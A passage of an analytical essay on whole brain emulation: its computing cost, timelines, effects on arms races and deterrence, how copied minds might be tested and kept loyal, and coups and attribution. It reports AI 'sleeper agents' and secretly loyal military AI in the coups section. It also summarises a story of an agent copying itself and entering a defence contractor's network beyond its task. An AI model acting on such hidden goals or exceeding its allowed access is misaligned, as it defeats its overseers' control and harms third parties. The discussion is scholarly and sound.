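The middle row is djbinder's central estimate. It assumes that engineers could drop a large share of the synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model. Without that assumption, the cost doubles. The last column uses all the AI computing power projected to exist worldwide at the end of 2026, so running 2,000 emulations would leave none for other AI systems. One per cent of that total would support 20 emulations.

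Hardware would also limit an emulation's speed. A simulated brain advances in steps of 100 microseconds, and every chip must finish its share of one step and exchange signals with the others before the next can begin. At human speed, each step can take the full 100 microseconds, but at five times human speed it can take only 20. Djbinder puts the calculation alone at about 11 microseconds, which leaves nine for communication at five times human speed and none at ten times. More chips would shorten the calculation, but at a hundred times human speed each step would have to take one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return. Hanson's example of an emulation running 260 times faster than a human would be impossible on such hardware.

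No existing simulation comes close to these speeds. In 2024 researchers simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, but the simulation ran about 120 times slower than real time, so an hour of brain activity would have taken about five days.

At $40,000 an hour, an emulation would cost about $350 million a year. Djbinder compares this with a senior professional who charges $200 an hour. For the same work, an emulation would cost 200 times as much at human speed and 40 times as much at five times human speed. The gap with AI is larger. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an emulation that took four hours to write it would cost $160,000. The 20,000 chips that hold one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Even if future models needed a hundred chips each, the same chips could run 200 copies.

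### Which minds come first

Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about a billion dollars, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s, for tens of billions, but says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. Djbinder broadly agrees, but thinks Schons has in mind a generic brain with fixed synapses, which would be of little use to anyone who wanted a copy of a particular person. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also says "likely a few decades away", but one of the institute's scientists helped write the report with Schons and Zanichelli, so this is hardly independent support.

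Djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten. AGI would speed up the neuroscience, but some of the work is physical and has to happen in order. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would probably need at least two batches to derive the rules and check them. They would then scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare it with the animal's behaviour, which might take two to four months. Preparing and scanning a human brain would take another two to four. If everything worked the first time, and somebody spent about $10 billion on equipment, the first human emulation might come six months after AGI. Djbinder thinks a year or more is more likely. AI developers would have the same AGI's help throughout.

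Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first to have subjective experience. The median probabilities were 50% for a machine learning system, 15% for a brain simulation, 10% for something else and 20% for no such system ever existing. They thought brain simulations were the most likely of these systems to be capable of experience in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning. They gave brain simulations a lower chance of being first because the field has progressed slowly, while machine learning systems already exist and attract enormous investment.

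The survey is only indirect evidence about the balance of power between states, because it was about consciousness, and an AI system could win a war or run an economy without being conscious. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. But the respondents had no obvious reason to favour one technology over the other, and their ranking matches djbinder's.

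Arriving after de novo AI would matter less if emulations could still compete with it, but djbinder doubts that they could. The brain evolved under tight limits of energy and chemistry, and much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An emulation has to reproduce all of this, while the designers of de novo AI can leave it out. If emulations can't compete, they would be worth running only for tasks that require a particular human being. Even for those tasks, djbinder thinks that biological people with AI tools could supply most of the trust and legitimacy for much less money.

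### How the estimates could fail

The later emulations come, the cheaper the computers will be, so a long delay would weaken the objection about cost. The table starts from a cost of $40,000 an hour in 2026 and shows two possible rates of decline.

| Year | Price halves every two years | Price halves every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2036 | $1,250 | about $7,100 |
| 2048 | about $20 | about $880 |

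The slower rate may be more accurate, since Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory has improved much more slowly than processing power. Even at that rate, an emulation in 2048 would cost only about four times as much as the $200 professional, and at the faster rate it would cost a tenth as much. The high price therefore rules out a large population of emulations only for the next decade or so. After that, the argument depends almost entirely on other AI having arrived first.

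Computers with more memory for each processor could also bring the price down. By djbinder's figures, the most expensive case needs only about 5,000 chips for its calculations, and the other 35,000 are needed only for their memory. Newer Nvidia chips hold up to 288 gigabytes, and the American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of memory, enough for the synapses of a whole human brain. Supercomputers of this class typically cost about $600 million, which many governments could afford.

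Distillation might save much more. An AI developer would train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation and run that instead. One published estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is about a thousandth of what a detailed simulation uses. If distillation achieved that whole saving, running the network would cost about $40 an hour. The emulation would have to live through a great deal of experience to produce the training data, but a subjective year at five times human speed would cost only about $70 million, which the developer could spread over any number of copies of the network.

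A distilled copy might not still be the same person. Djbinder thinks distillation might capture how someone responds over the next few seconds, but is much less confident that it could capture how her beliefs change over months. A distilled copy could have the same weakness as the language model trained on a diary. That would matter to a government that wanted a copy of its best negotiator, though an employer might not care.

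djbinder regards a halt to AI development as the most favourable case for emulation, because it would remove the competition from AI. Multiplying two guesses of 10% gives a 1% chance of a world where emulations are useful and a halt is politically possible. The halt would also have to last. If it began before AGI, researchers might need 20 years or more to develop emulation without AGI's help. If the halt had a 2% chance of collapsing each month, it would have a 78% chance of surviving one year and less than a 1% chance of surviving twenty. Emulation would benefit mainly from a halt that began after AGI and allowed the AGI to work on neuroscience. Even then, a treaty that limited large computing clusters might also forbid the machines that emulations run on.

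A few emulations of important people might matter even at the currently estimated cost. Running one adviser throughout a two-week crisis would cost about $13 million and, at five times human speed, would give her 70 days to think. An intruder who stole a weapons designer's file could question her in a hundred one-hour sessions for about $4 million. Stealing the file would take longer than earlier writers assumed, because sending 3.5 petabytes at 100 gigabits a second takes more than three days, and the owner might notice. The designer would also have to be dead, because the scan destroys the brain. States might scan valued officials when they died, but probably few leaders would volunteer sooner or trust an early copy with decisions about war.

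*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the possibility that a true human emulation could make itself more intelligent and then prevent a disaster caused by AI. If this worked, a single emulation could be decisive. Djbinder objects that small chemical changes alter people's personalities, so making someone far more intelligent would be a much larger and less predictable intervention. It might also be harder to check than changes to an AI whose design the developers control.

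### What few and slow emulations would change

If djbinder's figures hold, nobody would hire emulations for ordinary work, because they would cost 40 to 200 times the price of a person. That would block Shulman's route to superorganisms, which starts with competition favouring workers who accept deletion. Hanson's emulated lawyers would not drive down wages either. In a war between two powers, the population at risk would still be human. A country with a few dozen emulations could not treat the loss of 90% of its citizens as temporary or regrow its population in ten weeks.

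Emulations would also come too late or cost too much to fulfil the hopes for better treaties. Placing two emulated inspectors in each of 10,000 data centres would take 400 million H100-equivalents in total, ten times the projected world total for 2026, and would cost about $7 trillion a year. Human inspectors with AI tools would have to do the work instead, and unlike emulations, they could not be reset afterwards.

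Stealing computing power would still be worthwhile, because the thief could run AI on it. A state that seized 20,000 chips could add one emulated soldier to its forces or, by the figures above, well over a thousand copies of a leading AI model. AI systems that share one final goal also count as a superorganism in Bostrom's sense, and such a group might be as hard to deter as the one Shulman described. Rivals also couldn't judge its character from the life of a human original, as they might with emulations.

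## Whether faster minds would outrun negotiation and deterrence

Writers on emulation disagree widely about speed. Shulman describes economies that double in weeks, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an emulation on current hardware is unlikely to think more than about five times as fast as a person. Both could be right, because an economy that could build its own workers would grow faster even if those workers thought at human speed. Faster minds would also finish research sooner and leave human leaders less time to respond.

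### What a head start would be worth

Once owners can copy workers, the supply of trained people no longer limits growth. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the number of emulations could grow as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them, if somebody would pay. If a chip factory with its own power stations and emulated staff could produce the equivalent of all three every four weeks, and its owners reinvested everything, it would double every four weeks. An economy made up of such factories would grow at the same rate.

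Shulman took the estimate of weeks from Hanson's growth model, which treats economic history as a sequence of periods of exponential growth. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, expected emulations to begin a new, faster period, as the arrival of humans, farming and industry had. If the economy now doubles every 20 years, a 250-fold acceleration would cut that to about four weeks. But three earlier transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and a 20-fold acceleration would give a doubling time of a year.

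The doubling time determines how much a head start matters. If two countries' economies both double every D weeks but one starts L weeks earlier, the leader's economy is 2^(L/D) times the size of the follower's.

| Doubling time | One-week lead | 26-week lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.07% larger | 1.7% larger | 3.5% larger |
| 1 year | 1.3% larger | 41% larger | twice as large |
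| 4 weeks | 19% larger | about 90 times as large | about 8,200 times as large |

The table assumes equal growth rates, so a leader 90 times as large as its follower keeps that ratio as both grow. A follower that began doubling every three weeks would need another 78 weeks to catch up.

Hanson did not expect the leader to take over the world. He doubted the first project could be much more than a year ahead, since ideas leak and a working emulation would attract enormous investment. The leader might also need months or years to satisfy regulators and find customers who could use its workers. In the table, a year's lead at a four-week doubling time amounts to a factor of thousands, so his view depends on competitors catching up before the fast growth begins.

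Shulman replied that a government could do without customers. It could scan a few loyal experts, fill its server farms with copies of them, and put the copies to work on research and military robots. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave the technology in private hands. He also thought such a project could keep its secrets, because leaks depend on whether the staff share its aims. The Manhattan Project had trouble keeping secrets from the Soviet Union partly because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it was better at keeping them from the Nazis.

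Even a partial leak would greatly reduce the leader's advantage. If the follower obtained the leader's methods after four weeks instead of 26, the leader would be twice the follower's size instead of 90 times. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) makes a similar case about AI systems, arguing that rivals may share a breakthrough and that a small lead is seldom decisive. It also acknowledges that a rival needs time to switch to a better method after learning of it. In an economy that doubles every four weeks, a three-month switch would put the follower behind by a factor of about nine.

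### Factories and experiments keep their own pace

Growing 90-fold in half a year requires 90 times as many chips and the power to run them. A country that began with ten power stations for its emulations would have to build 890 more in six months. Shulman's answer was a fully automated manufacturing base using advanced nanotechnology, which could exploit idle minerals and energy and perhaps double in much less than a week. Nobody has this technology, so his fastest growth rates assume that emulations would soon invent it. Without it, the doubling time might be closer to the years that people now take to build a chip plant.

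Physical work would also limit how quickly research could advance. Suppose a weapons programme normally takes ten years, with six spent on thinking and four on building and testing. With emulations running at five times human speed, it would take 5.2 years. At 100 times human speed, they would finish the thinking in about three weeks, but the programme would still take just over four years, only about 14 months less. Hanson expected that most physical processes in ordinary business would also suit human speeds at first, so much faster minds might not be worth the cost of their hardware.

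Software is different because it requires little physical construction. If an attack on a rival's computers takes ten years of thinking and a month of testing, emulations running at 100 times human speed could prepare it in under ten weeks, while emulations running at five times human speed would need about two years. The maximum speed of emulations therefore matters most for the kind of attack that Eckersley and Sandberg feared.

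A state would also need time to add new experts. It could take only hours or days to copy a physicist the state had already scanned, but if it needed a virologist and had never scanned one, it would have to wait months for the scan.

### The motive to strike before the lead exists

As in the earlier dispute over 10 million gold pieces, a country that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight now. How far behind it expects to fall depends on the doubling time. Two equal countries might dispute something worth 100, where a war would cost each of them 10. If each country's chance of winning is its share of their combined economic output, fighting now is worth 40 to either side. If one country expects its rival to gain a 26-week lead at a four-week doubling time, it expects its own chance of winning to fall to about 1%. The rival will then be able to get about 89 by fighting, so it will have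 no reason to leave the weaker country more than 11, which is less than the 40 that country can expect from attacking now.

At a 20-year doubling time, the same lead would only reduce the weaker country's chance to 49.6%, and a roughly even split would still suit both sides. With these invented numbers, the motive to attack appears once the expected lead exceeds about five weeks in the fast economy, or 24 years in the slow one.

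Leaks would weaken this motive but could create another. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) suggested that the leader in nanotechnology weapons might attack everybody else "before the tables turned". A country that led in emulation and expected spies to erase its lead within a month would have the same reason to use that lead quickly.

The rising country could promise not to exploit its lead, but Patell and Guest (2026), writing about advanced AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why its rivals might not believe the promise. Penalties that look large today may be trivial after rapid growth. For example, a government might deposit 5% of its annual output with a neutral bank and agree to forfeit the money if it attacked. If its economy then grew 90-fold, the deposit would be less than 0.06% of its annual output. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more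 feasible when rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible.

Nuclear weapons could outweigh the motive to attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attack, the prize must exceed

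(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 910 when π is 10%, but only about 12 when π is 90%. Research by emulations would therefore be most dangerous if it raised π, for instance by finding a way to track submarines. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that even AGI could make a disarming strike reliable. Defenders can use decoys, move weapons at random and keep critical systems off networks. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation, and thinking faster would not change that.

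In the same collection, however, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise says some leaders may take preventive action when a rival seems about to gain power rapidly. Patell and Guest note that writers on the subject disagree dramatically about how likely this is.

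Fast growth would also make mistakes about the balance of power more common. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two sides might go to war with each believing it would probably win. Emulations would be as hard to count, and any count would quickly go out of date. If a rival's strength doubled every four weeks, an eight-week-old intelligence report would understate it by a factor of four.

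### How closely a race to superintelligence resembles this one

The closest worked-out case concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Those who want the United States to race for it assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if they are right, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The rival could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. It could also try to steal the research to erase the leader's lead, and would have more reason to attack if the theft failed.

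Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would be decisive only if the jump in capability were extremely rapid and undermined nuclear deterrence. With gradual progress, rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. An emulation project could produce a rapid enough jump if it succeeded late, when a government already had enough computers to run millions of copies. The jump would be too slow at the costs djbinder estimates, because they would keep the number of emulations small.

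Their reasons for optimism carry over less well. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, a state should hold back whenever it thinks its rival is more than one in nine likely to do the same. They argue that racing is unattractive even for the winner, who might lose control of the machine or see a few people use it to end democracy at home.

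A government might worry less about losing control of copies of its own officers. If that raised the value of racing alone to 9, the government would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the value rose above 10, the government would race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the two states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also expect that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian computing, because the project would need unusually large data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. Emulations, however, would be the economy's workforce and run in its data centres, so inspectors would need the kind of access that Shulman's joint teams were meant to provide.

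### A second technological jump

A later invention might upset a balance of power that survived the arrival of emulations. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that even if several powers came through the first transition, a later jump might give one of them a decisive advantage and the chance to form a singleton. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), which draws on Bostrom, also allows that a world of several powers could become a singleton as relations between them change.

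The obvious candidate is a jump from emulations to de novo AI, which emulations might bring about. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine researchers who could study for a hundred years in eight hours, then split into a million copies running a thousand times faster than people. He asked whether they would really be unable to build a superhuman AI within a month. Studying for a century in eight hours means running at about 110,000 times human speed, which is far beyond djbinder's ceiling. But a million copies at five times human speed would still do over 400,000 years of thinking in a month, if their owner could afford the computers. Not all of that thinking would be useful, because some of the work would have to happen in sequence.

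Hanson thought that a few years of rapid growth might lead to a still faster period, or to ultimate limits on growth. If another 250-fold acceleration followed the first, the economy would double in under three hours, and an economy one day ahead of another would be nearly 500 times larger. This figure is so extreme that it is probably a stronger reason to doubt that the pattern would continue than to expect such growth. Bostrom's warning depends on only one more large jump, and it applies at any growth rate if the new technology lets its owner disarm everyone else.

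The powers that survived the first jump would know what to expect from a second, so they could agree in advance to share the next breakthrough or build it together. But each would also know how much it could gain by building it alone. If de novo AI comes first, as djbinder expects, emulations are unlikely to provide the second jump.

### Negotiating across a gap in speed

At 100 times human speed, an emulated delegation would have nearly two subjective years to think during a week of talks with human ministers. It could draft a reply to every likely proposal and rehearse each meeting many times. At five times human speed, it would have five weeks, and a human government with a large staff and good software could probably cope with that.

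A fast mind would also find waiting harder. Hanson observed that interest rates would seem smaller to fast emulations, making investment in the future less attractive to them. The same applies to cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an emulated ruler values each subjective year at 95% of the one before, and the two sides deal with each other once a year. At human speed, her δ is 0.95, well above the 0.5 that cooperation needed in the earlier example. At five times human speed, it is 0.77. At 100 times, the next round is a century away for her and δ falls below 0.01, so future cooperation is worth almost nothing to her. Dealing every three or four days would restore δ to 0.95, but the human side would have to keep to that schedule too.

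If human leaders can't keep up, they may hand over the decision. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and encourage states to delegate nuclear launches to AI. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A government might be more willing to trust an emulated general whose original it had known for thirty years than an AI. If she ran at 100 times human speed, a thirty-minute missile warning would give her 50 hours to look for signs of a false alarm, although the sensors would still produce only half an hour of new data.

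Experts on the AGI race disagree about whether speed makes a crisis more likely. In a RAND collection, Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument would apply to emulations only if their arrival ended the uncertainty. But in an economy that doubled every month, governments would have to keep revising their estimates of what rivals can do long after the first emulation.

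Fast negotiators on both sides could also reach agreement sooner. Talks that would take people two months would take less than 15 hours at 100 times human speed. Rendall and colleagues think AGI could help states by monitoring arms control agreements and perhaps by making commitments binding, and emulations might do some of this too. Human approval would then be the slow part. If both economies doubled every four weeks and their parliaments took three weeks to ratify a treaty, the economies would be 68% larger by the time it came into force. A fixed cap on the number of emulations would be out of date by then, but a fixed ratio between the two sides' emulation populations could still hold.

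Parliaments could avoid some of the delay by deciding beforehand what their negotiators may accept. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions will have to respond to rapid change far faster than they were designed to, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people start work on them early. Tomasik adds that governments that consider the problem of AI decades ahead are less likely to panic and arm, because they can see that they have time to try negotiation before they lose much ground.

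## Whether copied minds can be kept loyal, and who would control them

A government that handed a missile crisis to an emulated general would be relying on her to want what her original had wanted. But she would have her own experiences, and many of them if she ran at high speed, so her loyalties might change. Shulman thought a government could prevent this by replacing each copy before it had time to change. Hanson doubted that minds managed this way would do their work well. If Shulman is right, rulers might no longer need the consent of the soldiers and officials they now depend on.

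### Choosing, testing and replacing copies

Under Shulman's method, a government can test some copies of a saved state severely and employ others, since they all begin alike. He suggested exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. In a staged situation, a copy might be offered a bribe by an apparent foreign agent, or ordered to arrest the country's judges, without knowing that the scene was fake. If she took the bribe, the government could try a different saved state. If she refused, the government could offer a larger bribe to a fresh copy with no memory of the first test.

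If 3,000 fresh copies each faced a different temptation and none gave in, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand such temptations would succeed. By djbinder's estimates, 3,000 tests of one subjective hour each, run at five times human speed, would cost about $24 million, which a government could easily afford. The result would apply only to the kinds of temptation the testers had thought of.

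Once the copies start work, they have different experiences and their values may drift. Suppose each working day has a 0.1% chance of changing a copy's loyalty. After a year of 250 working days, about 22% of the copies will have changed, and after ten years about 92%. If the government replaces every copy each evening with a fresh one from the same saved state, the share never rises above 0.1%.

But a police officer who starts afresh every morning must rely on a briefing, which gives whoever writes it a great deal of power over her. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on how advanced AI could make institutions last, suggests that for important decisions the institution could start several fully reset minds, brief them in different ways and let them discuss what to do. Jobs that need a long memory would go to long-running minds, which minds with less context would supervise and retest.

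The report also suggests majority votes. If each of eleven long-serving commanders had an independent 22% chance of having changed sides, the chance that a majority had done so would be only about 2%. Voting would not help if the same event had made them all change sides.

### What loyalty might cost

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that short-lived copies of a single version waste what they learn. Copies in different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge their knowledge into one mind. A government that insists on one saved state must therefore compromise between jobs. Suppose a generalist scores 80 out of 100 at policing, logistics and drone repair, while each specialist scores 100 at her own job and 50 at the other two. The generalist has the best average, but each specialist would do her own job better.

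The government could keep a separate saved state for each job, but it would have to test each one, and test it again whenever it added new training. It might prefer to accept the generalist's weaker performance. A firm whose workers were 20% worse than its competitors' would lose customers, but a ruler who feared a coup might accept workers that much worse in exchange for security.

Hanson also thought that extra loyalty would make minds less agile. Genetic and cultural evolution have long been fitting people for strongly loyal teams, so he expected that making them even more loyal would make them worse in other ways. He also doubted that anyone could easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it. He took Shulman to be imagining values as a small file that many minds could share. *AGI and Lock-in* gives Hanson's doubt some support, since it describes human values as a mixture of habits,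 intuitions and patterns of thought that new experiences might shift.

The argument from evolution is weaker. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and someone who would sacrifice everything for a ruler might leave fewer. That could explain why human loyalty has limits, even if greater loyalty would not make people less intelligent. A government could also look for a suitable person instead of altering one. If one person in 100 is loyal enough and, independently, one in 100 is able enough, a country of 50 million has 5,000 candidates who are both.

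Experiments on emulations could settle much of this, though nobody can run them yet. Researchers could start 200 copies of one officer, train half of them to be more loyal and give all 200 the same unfamiliar problems. If the more loyal half did worse, Hanson would be right about agility. Researchers could also put copies in different jobs for a year and repeat the staged tests every month. If loyalties changed slowly, a government could reset its staff rarely, and the staff would keep most of what they had learned.

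### Errors in the copy, and attempts to correct them

Shulman and Hanson both assumed that an emulation would start out with its original's character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives reasons to doubt this. A difference of one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how a person thinks, so small errors in the rules for learning could change an emulation's personality. Yet patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. A faulty emulation might therefore do well in an interview on its first morning and become a rather different person over the following weeks. Copies replaced every hour would have little time to change, but emulations serving as generals or ministers would have to run for longer and so would be more at risk.

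A government might not care how closely a copy resembled the original person, as long as the copy passed its tests. If the copy failed, the government could alter it and try again. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which a company does this to Emma, an emulation built from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company lets Emma believe that she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. After each wrong choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It also checks whether her loyalty survives betrayal and bereavement, and makes her averse to reflecting on her own values. Eventually it prepares special editions of her for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

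One stage of Emma's training takes about 10 million subjective years. That would cost about $700 trillion by djbinder's estimates, so the first governments to try this would have to manage with far less testing.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment, including deception, brainwashing, constant surveillance and the denial of any political voice. Emma's consent would not excuse them. The company has to deceive her for the tests to work, so she cannot give informed consent, and the same treatment produces any approval she expresses later. The deception might also make her loyalty fragile. An army of Emmas would be loyal partly because they did not know how they were made loyal, and an enemy who could prove it to them might turn many of them at once. Her makers' precautions against reflection would reduce that risk, though they might somewhat impair her judgement.

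A company might argue that if it held back, a less scrupulous competitor would win. Bradley and Saad reply that this excuse is self-fulfilling, because every developer who acts on it adds to the competition the others fear. Rival states could behave the same way, each brainwashing its soldiers because it expects the other to.

### Orders that nobody refuses

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that soldiers, civil servants and workers hold some power because even a dictator cannot do without them. AI systems loyal to one person would remove that check, and copies of one loyal person could do the same.

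Suppose a ruler needs twenty commanders to fire on a crowd, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 88%. If all twenty are fresh copies of one officer and receive the same order in the same circumstances, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of a refusal is only about 10%. The ruler can also try the order on a test copy first. If the copy refuses, he can look for another officer who will obey. A ruler with a human army can't be sure in advance whether it will shoot, and that uncertainty may keep him from giving some orders.

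Uniformity is also dangerous for the ruler. If each soldier in a human army of a million has an independent 1% chance of mutinying, about 10,000 will mutiny, and the rest can arrest them. In an army of copies, almost all the soldiers might mutiny after hearing one argument that the testers never tried.

Whoever chose the saved states, ran the tests and held the computers would control the copies, and that might not be the head of state. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that the leaders of an AI project could make military systems secretly loyal to themselves. Researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents" that hide their aims until they can act on them. Similarly, the head of an emulation laboratory could copy an officer who was secretly devoted to him and supply the copies to the army. He might not need the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other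 forces from intervening.

The report recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent anyone from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. A constitution could likewise require the army, the police and the parliamentary guard to use copies of different people, with a different body testing each group. If a plot needed all three groups and each had an independent 10% chance of joining, the chance that all three would join is 0.1%. If all three groups were copies of the same person, that chance could be as high as 10%. The requirement would have to be in place before a ruler gained control of all the computers.

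### Whether force could replace loyalty

A ruler who couldn't find loyal volunteers might use force. Caplan expects humans to feel too little sympathy for emulations to give them legal protection. Without that protection, he thinks the main selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what each worker can do. An owner could find out by starting a few dozen copies of a worker and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain for doing less. Owners would also choose docile people to copy, so he sees little danger of organised rebellion. (Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, and considers this a good outcome for humans.) On Econlib (2016), he compared the choice of docile emulations to the old practice of sending rebellious slaves to "breakers".

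Hanson answered in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that slave owners used pain and close control mainly for simple work such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. For complex work, they often let slaves make decisions and keep part of what they earned. He expects most emulations to do complex jobs, where debt would motivate them well enough without slavery. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some of the post's historical claims were wrong and others debatable.

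In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson added that owners would put so much weight on docility only if rebellions were frequent and damaging. Docile workers are also poorly suited to jobs that require creativity, initiative or persuasion. Either way, slaves would be at a disadvantage against free workers. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he argued that the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will, because the first scans would destroy the brain. A totalitarian state might be willing to kill people this way.

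Even if Hanson is right about most jobs, the exceptions could keep a regime in power. His examples of work suited to full control include advancing on a simple front line. He also concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill every job in which slavery was efficient. Weapons research might be another exception. Caplan considered Soviet nuclear scientists a powerful example, though he accepted that slave labour under the Soviets and Nazis was usually unproductive.

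Owners could lose some control over emulated workers who think much faster than humans. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that a human who checked on such workers once a day might see them only once every three or four of their years. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. At five times human speed, however, only five days would pass for the workers between daily inspections, and an owner could probably keep control.

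### Regimes that could outlast their founders

Shulman imagined a state with a loyal copy assigned to watch each of the other residents. Such a state could stop people from building weapons of mass destruction and regulate experiments on emulated minds. It could also enforce a liberal democratic constitution or impose permanent totalitarianism. The result would depend on the values of the person who was copied and on who gave the copies orders. If emulation needs as much computing power as djbinder estimates, watching 50 million people this way would take a trillion H100-equivalents, about 25,000 times the projected world total for 2026. AI that needs less computing power could probably do the watching much sooner.

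Rulers might also reset the people they governed. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky describes communities of digital people whose software could block a change of ruler or religion, or return everyone to an earlier state if such a change occurred. The same software could protect human rights and stop dictators from gaining power. Outsiders could still hack or destroy the computers, though that would be harder if the computers were light-years away.

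*AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and internal rebellion among the reasons governments have fallen or changed course. Writers disagree about how much ageing matters. Caplan argued that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If that result is a good guide, an emulated dictator would gain little from not ageing unless she also had loyal soldiers and officials. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that an institution based on advanced AI could probably eliminate internal drift, though not every possible source of it can be ruled out.

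### A treaty partner with no fear of revolt

Other states might welcome a regime that was sure to last, because no successor would come along to repudiate its treaties. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a ruler who expects to lose power gives less weight to future rounds. The ruler in the earlier example had a δ of 0.95 at human speed. If she also had a 10% chance of losing power each year, her δ would fall to about 0.86. If loyal copies reduced that chance to 0.1%, it would stay at about 0.95. Cooperation requires a δ of about 0.93 when cheating takes ten rounds to detect, so she would keep the treaty only if she had the loyal copies.

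But the secure ruler would also have less to fear if cooperation broke down. An arms race or lost trade makes a country's people poorer, and they may overthrow the ruler who caused it. If she no longer fears this, joint defection might be worth 2 to her instead of 1. The δ needed for cooperation would then rise to about 0.96, so she would cheat too.

Her cheating might also take longer to discover. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle, and copies chosen for their loyalty would keep the secret just as well. If detection took twenty rounds instead of ten, the threshold would be about 0.97 even at the original penalty. Such a regime might therefore be a fairly good partner in a treaty on large missile fields, which satellites can see, but a poor one in a ban on secret weapons research.

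Emulated officers could reassure other states in a way that human officers cannot. North could let South test copies of the officers who guard its missiles to see whether they would obey an order to break the treaty. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests a more ambitious version, in which rival states jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between their values and give those systems the military power to enforce it. After these tests, South would still have to stop North's ruler from replacing the officers overnight with copies of somebody more obedient. That would require some control over which saved copies North could run, and a ruler who had just freed herself from depending on her own officers might refuse to give a foreign government that control.

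## Whether punishment and reputation could still work

A treaty that let South vet North's officers would still need a penalty in case North broke it. To impose one, South would have to notice the breach, work out who was responsible, reach them and make them regret it. This is easier with humans than with copied minds, because a human body leaves fingerprints, can be in only one place at a time and stays in a locked cell.

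### Which copy did it

If a bank employs 200 copies of one systems engineer and one copy steals from it, passwords and coding style won't identify the thief, because all 200 copies share them. The other 199 will truthfully deny the theft, and the thief can deny it sincerely too if she has since reset herself to a state saved before it. If she was a short-lived copy, the bank may have deleted her before anyone noticed that money was missing.

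The bank could punish one copy at random, but that would hardly deter anybody. If there are 200 copies, and the thief gains 10 from the theft and would lose 1,000 if punished, her expected loss is only 5.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In their opening story, set in 2030, somebody lets an AI improve a home internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls because an agent in the group has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody admits to running the agent listed in the logs, and several of the others no longer exist.

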